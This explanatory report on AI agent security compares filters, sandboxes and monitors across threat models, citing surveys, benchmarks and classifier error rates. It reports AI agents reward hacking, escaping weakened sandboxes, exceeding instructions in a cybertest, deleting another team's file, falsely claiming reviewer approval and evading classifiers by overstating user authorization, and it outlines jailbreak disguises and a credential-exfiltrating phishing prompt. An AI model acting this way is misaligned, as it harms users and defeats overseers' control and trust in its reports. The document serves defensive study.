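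- Defense (D, from 0 to 15) adds up five factors worth up to 3 points each: input guardrails, execution isolation, action controls, output guardrails and monitoring.

An agent counts as well defended if D is at least 7, and as broadly exposed if A is at least 5. Of the 100 agents, 11 were both, 33 were well defended with narrow exposure, 40 were broadly exposed with weak defenses, and 16 had narrow exposure and weak defenses. In total, 44 were well defended, which requires slightly less than half the available points.

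The project also combines blast radius (B), attack surface (A) and defense (D) into one score, B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5), where higher is better. When D is 7, the score equals the blast radius. An agent with an attack surface of 6, a weak defense score of 3 and a blast radius of 3 scores about 2.1, which Adversa AI's bands label "critical risk". If its blast radius were 9, it would score about 6.2 and fall in the "minimal risk" band, although it could do far more damage and would have no better protection. This is partly deliberate, because Adversa AI designed the score to favor capability as well as defense, but it makes the combined score a poor guide to containment, and the five defense factors are more informative.

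Input and output guardrails, which are mostly filtering, can earn up to 6 points, isolation and action controls, which are mostly containment, can earn another 6, and monitoring accounts for the remaining 3. The written report does not average each factor across all 100 agents, but its descriptions of the classes show that the balance varies widely. General assistants rely mostly on input guardrails and have little isolation and few limits on actions. Agents that run cloud infrastructure show the reverse pattern, averaging about 2 out of 3 on isolation, while half of them score zero on input guardrails. Agents that control a whole computer have the lowest isolation scores of any class, and all of them score zero on output guardrails.

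These results fit the idea that products developed from chatbots kept a chatbot's defenses, while infrastructure products kept the defenses of their own industry. They do not fit a general preference for filtering, since output guardrails are the weakest factor across the group. However, that factor also includes blocking channels through which data can leak, such as links to images.

The scores also depend heavily on what vendors publish. Adversa AI awards 3 points only for controls that outsiders can verify, at most 2 for those a vendor documents in technical detail, and at most 1 for those it infers from the agent's design. Only 17% of the defense credits had public evidence behind them. Neelou told Help Net Security that this means evidence from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents (*Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*). The other 83% may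 therefore include controls that work well. Isolation was among the least verifiable factors, so an excellent sandbox would score poorly if its maker kept the details private.

Neelou and colleagues report that sandboxing cuts an agent's remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, and container or cloud isolation by about 6. These are not measured reductions in harm. According to the web page for Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, the assessment is not a penetration test or a hands-on audit. Isolation also counts toward the defense score, so some of the apparent benefit probably comes from the scoring.

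### Counting papers on defenses

The two-thirds figure comes from *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. It found that 66% dealt with attacks on what an agent perceives, including prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). Only four papers (4.7%) dealt with the agent's actions, including tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape. Hossain and colleagues call this misaligned with real-world risk. But they count papers by the weakness studied, not the remedy, and the best remedy for prompt injection may be a network rule.

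Hossain and colleagues also report that research on attacks outpaces work on defenses by 3.9 to 1. Two other surveys found slightly more work on defenses. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 37 papers on attacks and 41 on defenses. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which has since been updated, includes 86 papers on threats and 92 that propose or evaluate a defense. The surveys probably differ this much because they used different search terms and rules for inclusion. Wang and colleagues, for example, accepted defenses designed for language models in general if they could extend to agents.

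The 41 defense papers in Wang and colleagues' survey provide the clearest division by layer. Eighteen work on text; 11 of these detect and remove malicious instructions, and 7 restructure prompts so that the model is less likely to obey them. Seven change the model or read its internal activity. Sixteen act on execution, meaning the agent's tool calls and their effects. The split is therefore 25 papers on text and models and 16 on execution. Two of the 16 check whether an action matches the user's task, which is a judgment about meaning and so closer to filtering. Counting those two as filtering changes the split to 27 and 14.

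Isolation accounts for only four of the 16. Three keep untrusted text away from the part of an agent that makes plans, and one isolates the environment where the agent runs. But the survey covers a single threat, so it cannot show how much research goes into sandboxes overall. For example, it would not include a paper on containing an agent that deletes files by mistake.

Shahriar and colleagues cover more threats. They gave each of 92 defense papers one or more labels, for a total of 212. The table matches each label to the nearest type of control.

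| Label in the survey | Papers | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by a second language model | 49 | Monitoring or filtering |
| Execution with limited capabilities | 30 | Containment |
| Input filtering | 29 | Filtering |
| Sandboxing and formal verification | 25 | Mostly containment |
| Structured queries | 18 | Nearest to filtering |
| Five other labels | 61 | Neither, or mixed |

Structured queries separate instructions from data in the prompt, but the model still has to follow that separation. If they are counted with input filtering, filtering has 47 labels and containment has 55. Containment stays slightly ahead if the largest group counts as monitoring, but filtering has as many as 96 labels if that group counts as filtering. The survey describes the systems in this group as evaluating inputs and proposed actions "asynchronously", which suggests monitoring, but some of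 its examples are guardrails that enforce rules while the agent runs. The survey also counts sandboxing together with formal verification (mathematical proof that a system obeys its rules), so it gives no separate figure for sandboxing.

Smaller surveys do not show how research is divided between filtering and containment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts 15 defense papers into 15 classes. It is useful as a list of methods, but it covers too few papers to show proportions. None of these surveys supports a single ratio, and averaging them would not help because they cover different threats and probably share papers.

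Even a perfect count of papers would be a weak measure of effort because, like the count of laboratories' publications, it would give small and large projects equal weight. Of the 92 defense papers in Shahriar and colleagues' survey, 36 discuss costs only in qualitative or theoretical terms, and many of these proposals lack large-scale testing. Convenience also affects what researchers study. In 56.8% of the survey's attack papers with a clear entry point, the attack enters through the user's query or the system prompt. Shahriar and colleagues think the likely reason is that such attacks are the easiest to test, since they need no tools, lasting memory or second agent.

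### Benchmarks and research priorities

Benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, show a clearer gap. Shahriar and colleagues found 124 benchmarks and datasets in the papers on threats, but 93 of them appeared in only one paper. Only four of the other 31 were built specifically for agent security. AgentDojo, with 97 tasks, and InjecAgent, with 1,054 cases, test prompt injection. AgentHarm, with 110 harmful tasks, and BrowserART test whether agents carry out harmful requests. The survey also describes a benchmark outside these four, SandboxEval, whose 51 tests check the security of the environment where code runs.

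Researchers have shared tests for injection and harmful requests, but the isolation benchmark in this survey is not yet a common standard. The survey does not count how many of the 124 benchmarks cover harmful text, injection or isolation. Many of the 27 other widely used benchmarks test general abilities or predate agents.

A widely used benchmark can still be immature. AgentHarm, for example, uses synthetic tools in place of real services. Tests with synthetic tools can show whether a model would try to send stolen data, but not whether a real network rule would stop it. Filters are easier to evaluate this way than sandboxes, which may be one reason the literature has more results on filters.

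Existing injection benchmarks can also make isolation look more practical than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that most spell out the whole task in the user's prompt, so an agent loses little if a defense keeps it from acting on what it reads. Real agents often need to follow a configuration file or decide what to do after seeing a result. The researchers built a benchmark, AgentPI, around such tasks and tested eight defenses on it. None combined strong protection, usefulness and speed. Execution-level defenses cost up to three times as much as running the agent without a defense, or refused so early that the agent could not finish complex tasks.

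Funders' calls for proposals could be a better sign of where future effort will go, provided an analyst counted the money awarded as well as the topics. Statements of research priorities are a weaker substitute because they do not show how much money each topic will receive. One such statement, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), came out of a meeting that Singapore organized in May 2026 to encourage public and private investment in safety research. Its update reflects the growing use and abilities of autonomous agents.

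### Isolation work that AI papers leave out

All these paper counts leave out most of the work behind containment, because much of it comes from decades of research on operating systems. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), another survey, describes researchers running model-written code in gVisor or Docker, general tools for isolating software. Adversa AI's highest isolation score likewise refers to Seatbelt, Landlock and Bubblewrap, which restrict programs on macOS or Linux. An agent developer can use any of these without anyone writing a new paper on AI. Prompt injection filters have no comparable body of earlier work, so one would expect more papers on them even if developers put equal effort into filtering and containment.

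Some agent products also inherit their defenses from older systems. About half of the 11 agents that Neelou and colleagues rate as both broadly exposed and well defended come from established business platforms. Those platforms already separated customers' data and limited access by job role before they added agents. Almost none of the agents that companies built from scratch around AI are in this group. Some of that difference may reflect better documentation at older companies. But new companies can also get the tools for isolation, so when their agents run without a sandbox, cost, convenience and product design are likelier causes than a shortage of research.

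## Matching the harms agents cause to the controls that can stop them

Filters and boundaries stop different harms, so how well a laboratory divides its effort between them depends on which harms its agents are likely to cause. Anthropic groups the security risks of agents into misuse by the user, misbehavior by the model, and attacks from outside. Misuse needs different controls depending on whether the user wants dangerous knowledge, wants the agent to attack someone, or passes on a harmful instruction without realizing it. These three kinds of misuse, together with misbehavior and outside attacks, make five threat models. Harm from any of them may also spread through an agent's memory or messages between agents.

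### A user seeking dangerous knowledge

Someone who wants to make a weapon may need only an explanation from a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

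Its successor speeds up scientific work further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise involving 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work.

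Even a perfect sandbox can't stop a model from explaining in plain text how to make a weapon, because the model opens no file, runs no command and contacts no outside address. The harm comes from the reply, which the product is built to deliver.

A filter can stop a harmful reply before the user reads it. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, Fable for everyone and Mythos for vetted organizations, and Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks. An older model, Opus 5, answers the blocked requests instead, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Such filters still fail sometimes. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security startup Gray Swan, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2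 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

A monitor cannot take back an answer that the user has read, but it can identify someone who keeps trying. If building a weapon takes many questions, the provider can close the account before the user has all the answers.

### A user directing an attack

A user who wants an agent to break into someone else's computers needs it to act, so containing the agent can help, but only if the user cannot change the containment boundary.

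There is strong evidence that agents have the necessary skills. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had already warned in June that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. Agents have also harmed outsiders when nobody asked them to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK government test in which Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The testers had given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. These results measure what agents can do, but provide little evidence of how often criminals succeed with them.

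Training a model to refuse is only a partial defense. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without its extra production safeguards. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with security tasks that were harmless or had both good and bad uses, but it also refused malicious requests least often, so the product's classifiers have to catch more of them.

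Defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, which makes it hard for the classifiers to tell them apart. Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (attacking a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses) and the writing of exploits, and Anthropic directs organizations with a legitimate need to apply for Mythos. Checking who the customer is can help distinguish defenders from attackers when the text of a request cannot. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, although an attacker could use the results as easily as the programmer who wrote the code.

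If the laboratory hosts the computer the agent runs on, an egress rule can keep the agent from contacting a victim, but the user can still copy the attack code and run it elsewhere. A user who runs the agent on their own machine can allow the connection. Monitoring is more likely to work here than with dangerous knowledge, because a break-in usually takes many steps and the provider may recognize the pattern partway through. An attacker can make the pattern harder to recognize by splitting the work between accounts or models.

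### An outsider using prompt injection

With prompt injection, the user and the laboratory both want the boundary to hold. The available attack success rates come from tests, and they have improved. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest rate yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card.

Skilled attackers still get through. Gray Swan runs public contests to collect prompt injections and jailbreaks. In its contest from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at all, but together they succeeded 157,308 times, so the average success rate is a poor guide to what a persistent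 expert can do. Gray Swan's summary does not give a separate rate for prompt injections.

A filter can examine web pages, files and tool results before the agent acts on them. Anthropic prefers to do this live, even though it slows the agent down, because a log is of little use afterwards. If an agent follows a planted instruction to send data out, the log records a successful call that the agent had permission to make.

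Some attacks through files never involve the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the simplest case, the attacker put a settings file in a code repository. The file contained a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the file and ran the hook as it started. Neither safety training nor a scanner on the model's input could have helped, because no model had to read or obey anything. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading a project's settings.

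Boundaries limit what an injection can achieve once the agent has obeyed it. NVIDIA's red team, whose job is to attack systems in order to find weaknesses, considers three limits mandatory for coding agents:

- The agent may connect only to known addresses, which keeps an attacker from collecting stolen files or controlling the machine remotely.
- It may not write outside the project folder, where a planted command in a startup file could later run without any sandbox.
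- It may not change its own configuration files, even inside the project folder, and no approval from the user should override this.

These limits leave some risks in place. The agent may already have access to secrets. Many sandboxes also share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw can let code escape. NVIDIA's guidance also does not cover manipulated output. An agent that follows injected instructions could add a security hole to the project's own code, which it is allowed to edit, and the user might then publish that code.

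### A user tricked into giving the instruction

Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise is the reverse of the weapons case. An employee received an email asking them to run something for a colleague, with a prompt ready to paste. The prompt included an instruction to encode the employee's cloud credentials before sending them, and Claude Code sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs.

The text contained nothing for a filter to flag, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. An egress rule or a limit on file access works here because neither depends on what the user wants.

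Anthropic's conclusion that only controls on the environment hold in this situation is slightly too strong. A filter that flagged any transfer of credentials to an unfamiliar address, whoever requested it, would probably catch some of these attacks. But encoded credentials are harder to recognize, and developers have legitimate reasons to use credentials in scripts. A filter strict enough to stop the theft reliably would in effect be a rule restricting outbound network traffic, but with a higher error rate.

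All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they show how Claude responded to that prompt, not how often employees fall for such emails. An attacker can also get past the boundary by sending data to an address on the approved list, as the researcher who found the flaw in Cowork did. Monitoring is likely to be too slow to stop a transfer that takes seconds, but a quick alert would let the company cancel the stolen credentials.

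### Overeager action by the model

Agents can act overeagerly without an attacker. Several groups have recently measured this or something close to it, and their figures range from 0% to more than 60%, mainly because they count different behavior in different settings.

Gray Swan's benchmark tests 20 models for reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without properly doing the task. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

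The benchmark includes tampering with a scoring program as well as crossing boundaries, so its rates measure more than overeager action. Its averages also weight all 25 scenarios equally, and real users' tasks may lead agents to misbehave more or less often than these do. Still, the large gap between models suggests that training can greatly change how often an agent misbehaves, even before any boundary restricts it.

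Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 support the same conclusion. The company deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often a model used files or credentials from outside it. Pogorelec gives the rate as 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) accurately describes this as a lower tendency to escape, since the tests measured what the models did when a way out existed. They do not show how well Anthropic's production sandboxes hold. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict. Even if the 3.1% rate held outside tests, 1,000 similar opportunities would produce about 31 violations.

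Records of real use avoid the problem of models recognizing a test. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the AI research organization Transluce used a language model to judge about 8,600 coding sessions. One of the two behaviors it looked for was weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. Severe cases of this appeared in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.0% of 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions. Some agents merged code into a project's main branch without authorization, and some falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their work. Neither figure should be used as a general rate, because the two datasets involved different users, models and tasks.

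Users' complaints give a better idea of what kinds of damage occur. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from public posts, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of them, destructive actions in 17.2% and misuse of credentials in 1.4%. About 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how often agents cause problems because people rarely post about sessions that went well. They suggest that agents destroy things far more often than they misuse credentials, although users are also more likely to notice a deleted folder than a leaked password. Network rules do little to prevent deletions, but limits on file access do more. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, lets users share a folder that the agent can write to but not delete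 from.

The most serious known cases happened during laboratories' security evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* covers both OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the break-ins by Claude models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic counts four incidents of its own and says a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

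Instructions reduce overeager action but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study by the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. Explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the stricter prompts increased cheating in four. The models also searched the web less and probed the test's infrastructure more. Cutting off web access would have prevented cheating through web searches for every model under any prompt, but the testers would have needed a separate boundary to protect the infrastructure.

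A boundary also does not stop an agent from misusing the access it allows. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A sandbox around the whole storage area would have allowed this. Letting the agent delete only its own team's files would have prevented it, and a filter that checked whether anyone was using the file might have too.

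Monitoring is most useful for overeager action that leaves evidence in the agent's work, such as a missing test or a false report of success. Staff should check the work rather than rely on the agent's account of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

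### Memory and other agents as routes for harm

An injection normally ends with the session. If it gets into material the agent keeps, such as saved memories, a project's instruction file or a scheduled agent's notes, the agent reads it again each time it starts. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more between sessions, but gives no figures for how often it happens.

A filter can scan saved material at the start of each session. NVIDIA's ban on changes to configuration files keeps a prompt-injected agent from rewriting its standing instructions, and deleting the sandbox after each task removes anything left there. Neither of these two controls fully protects a memory that the agent is supposed to update. A stricter design would let the agent save facts but not instructions, though a model may still treat a saved fact as an instruction.

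Harm can also spread between agents. A main agent can usefully isolate itself from an untrusted page by sending a helper to read it and return only a few facts. But if the main agent trusts the helper's answer more than it would trust the page, an attacker who controls the helper gains that trust. People can spread an attack by accident too. When Anthropic's staff shared the phishing prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

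Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how agents copy one another's cheating, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These experiments concern cheating on tasks, and planted instructions may spread at a different rate. But they show a weakness in filters that only mark bad work as rejected, since other agents can still read it and learn from it. Removing the work from the shared record, or keeping each agent's record separate, would prevent other agents from seeing it.

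### The controls compared

The table puts the five threat models and two routes together.

| Threat or route | What a filter can do | What a boundary can do | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User seeks dangerous knowledge | Block the answer; this is the main defense | Nothing, if the answer is plain text | Identify repeated attempts |
| User directs an attack | Block clear requests, but defenders make similar ones | Block access to victims, if the user cannot change the rules | Recognize a long attack partway through |
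| Outsider uses prompt injection | Catch many planted instructions, but not code that runs without the model | Limit theft and lasting changes, but not sabotage of files the agent may edit | Raise a live alert; later logs may look normal |
| User is tricked | Little, if it treats the user's request as permission | Block the transfer or hide the credentials; this is the main defense | Prompt the company to cancel stolen credentials |
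| Model takes overeager action | Make it less frequent and stop some risky commands | Block access beyond the task, but not misuse of necessary access | Find false claims and damage, often afterwards |
| Poisoned memory | Scan saved material before each session | Protect instruction files and delete old sandboxes | Trace which sessions read the material |
| Misplaced trust between agents | Scan messages and remove bad work | Separate agents' records and permissions | Detect behavior that is spreading |

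### Who can enforce a boundary

The table assumes that someone is willing and able to enforce each control. Who that is depends on where the agent runs.

**A laboratory that hosts everything** can enforce all three kinds of control. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session and that the user cannot reconfigure. Hosting also lets a laboratory give different customers different filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company's cyber and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone. In its own training and testing, however, a laboratory is also the user, and no outside provider will correct a boundary that its staff have set up badly.

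A customer who runs an agent on their own machine shares control with the laboratory. With a product such as Claude Code, the model and its filters stay on the provider's servers, while the sandbox is on the customer's computer. The laboratory can supply a good sandbox and turn it on by default, but the customer can turn it off. The sandbox is valuable against prompt injection, phishing and accidents, all of which the customer wants to prevent, but it gives almost no protection against a customer who is planning an attack.

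NVIDIA recommends that businesses set company-wide bans on access to sensitive files and addresses, which no employee can override. Anthropic matches the strength of the boundary to what users can judge. Developers can often tell whether a shell command is dangerous. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Office workers are less likely to understand the commands, so Cowork's isolation does not depend on their approval.

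Anyone who downloads a model's open weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it without its developer. An honest company can add good filters and boundaries, but a malicious user can leave them out and retrain the model to refuse less. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating tests, though the two that cheated most, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are closed. The developer of an open-weight model can influence such behavior through training, but after release it cannot add a filter that every user must keep.

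The only boundaries left against a malicious holder of a model's weights are those around the victims' own systems. Anthropic keeps its weights private but gives a similar reason for the timing of its releases. In April 2026 it judged the potential damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great for general release. It expects to release models of similar ability more widely as defenders strengthen critical systems and its own safeguards improve.

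## Judging a filter

To judge a filter, a reader needs to know how often it misses harmful material, how often it blocks harmless material, and how much computing power it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on all three. They say much less about the traffic their filters never check, although this can matter more. For example, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months.

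### From a cheap check to a decision

Large filters usually work in stages, because checking every message carefully would be slow and expensive. A small, fast classifier checks everything and flags suspect exchanges. A slower model then checks only those against a written policy. Depending on the result, the system may block the answer, refuse the request, hand it to another model or alert staff.

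OpenAI's Safety Reasoner works this way for subjects such as biology and self-harm. OpenAI first runs small, high-recall classifiers, which catch nearly everything relevant but raise many false alarms. They identify only the subject of a conversation, such as biology. Safety Reasoner then compares the model's output with the policy and assigns it to one of many detailed categories, which determine the response. For images and the video generator Sora 2, it checks the output step by step and can block it in real time. When it runs in the background, users may read an answer before it finishes checking.

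An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from thousands of labeled examples, so staff must retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts, and staff can give it a new policy without retraining it. This flexibility takes a lot of compute, with safety reasoning using up to 16% of the total in some launches. It may also reduce accuracy, since OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of the tool.

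OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives Safety Reasoner an accuracy score of 52.2% on a test that applies several policies to each piece of text and counts a result as correct only if every label matches. A model can score low on this test even if it is usually right about each policy. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, a model that was right 93.7% of the time on each policy would score about 52%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or separate misses from false alarms. The score is therefore useful for ranking models (GPT-5 scored 43.2%), but it does not show how much harmful material gets through.

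### Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025 to the current design

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers for the narrower job of stopping jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic used these rules to generate large amounts of artificial training text, so it could respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating more. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the answer as the model produced it.

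Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and compute costs by 23.7%. In a contest with cash rewards, participants found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the forbidden questions. Anthropic's original announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), explains that the 0.38-point figure comes from an updated version, which the company tested on synthetic attacks. An earlier prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people, but it refused too many harmless requests.

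Attackers then exploited the system's separate checks on prompts and answers. They scattered a harmful question through innocent-looking text, or had the model use code words for chemicals, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of hard science questions correctly without a disguise, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. A successful jailbreak may therefore produce poor advice, although the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less. Government testers in the United States and Britain also found weaknesses. One of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure the system, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through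 collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

The current design examines the prompt and answer together. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that combines signals from the model's internal activity at each token. The model has already computed these signals, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted combination of the two scores. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

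Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares this system with three earlier designs that the researchers tested.

| Design | Compute, relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
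|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the firmest of these results. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop from the 2025 refusal rate of 0.38%. Compared with the version of the old design in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused even less than the new system.

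The evidence on attack resistance is weaker than the table suggests because the counts are so small. If the new system were no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. An attack counts as serious only if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, so one dangerous answer is not enough. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing, but experts outside the rewards program found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-classifier design, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

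How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to the flagged request. With Claude Fable, it goes to a weaker model. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% above, because it counts whole sessions and includes cybersecurity.

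A benchmark better shows how much a filter hinders users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, than Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. The cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. The same post reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. Sending a suspicious request to a weaker model can therefore make an attack easier.

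### Filtering tool results and commands

An agent also needs filters on the material its tools return and on the actions it is about to take. Claude Code's auto mode has both, with a probe on tool results and a classifier for riskier commands.

The command classifier also works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block if in doubt gives a one-word verdict. If the verdict is to block, the same model reviews the same material and reasons through the decision. Most commands pass the first stage, which saves the compute that reasoning about them would take.

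Anthropic gives this classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own explanations so the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes tool results so instructions planted in a web page do not reach the classifier. The classifier loses some context this way. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepted this loss partly because the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it had the extra text. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

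After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system calls in a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. Retries make false alarms tolerable, since each one usually adds only a single step. They also let an overeager agent look for a way around the block. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of those models' system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers, including by overstating what the user had authorized.

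Anthropic has since added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. This resembles a containment rule, but a model still has to recognize that an action belongs to the category.

### What the error rates mean for 10,000 actions

In Anthropic's first published tests, auto mode caught about 83% of overeager actions and blocked about 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, if an agent took 10,000 actions, of which 100 were overeager, auto mode would miss about 17 overeager actions and block about 40 harmless ones.

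| | 100 overeager actions | 9,900 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | About 40 |
| Allowed | 17 | About 9,860 |

The classifier blocks about 123 actions, and a third of those blocks are mistakes. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were overeager, the same classifier would catch about 8, miss about 2, and still block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. A developer who wants to know how much users will trust the blocks therefore needs both the classifier's error rates and an estimate of how often agents overreach.

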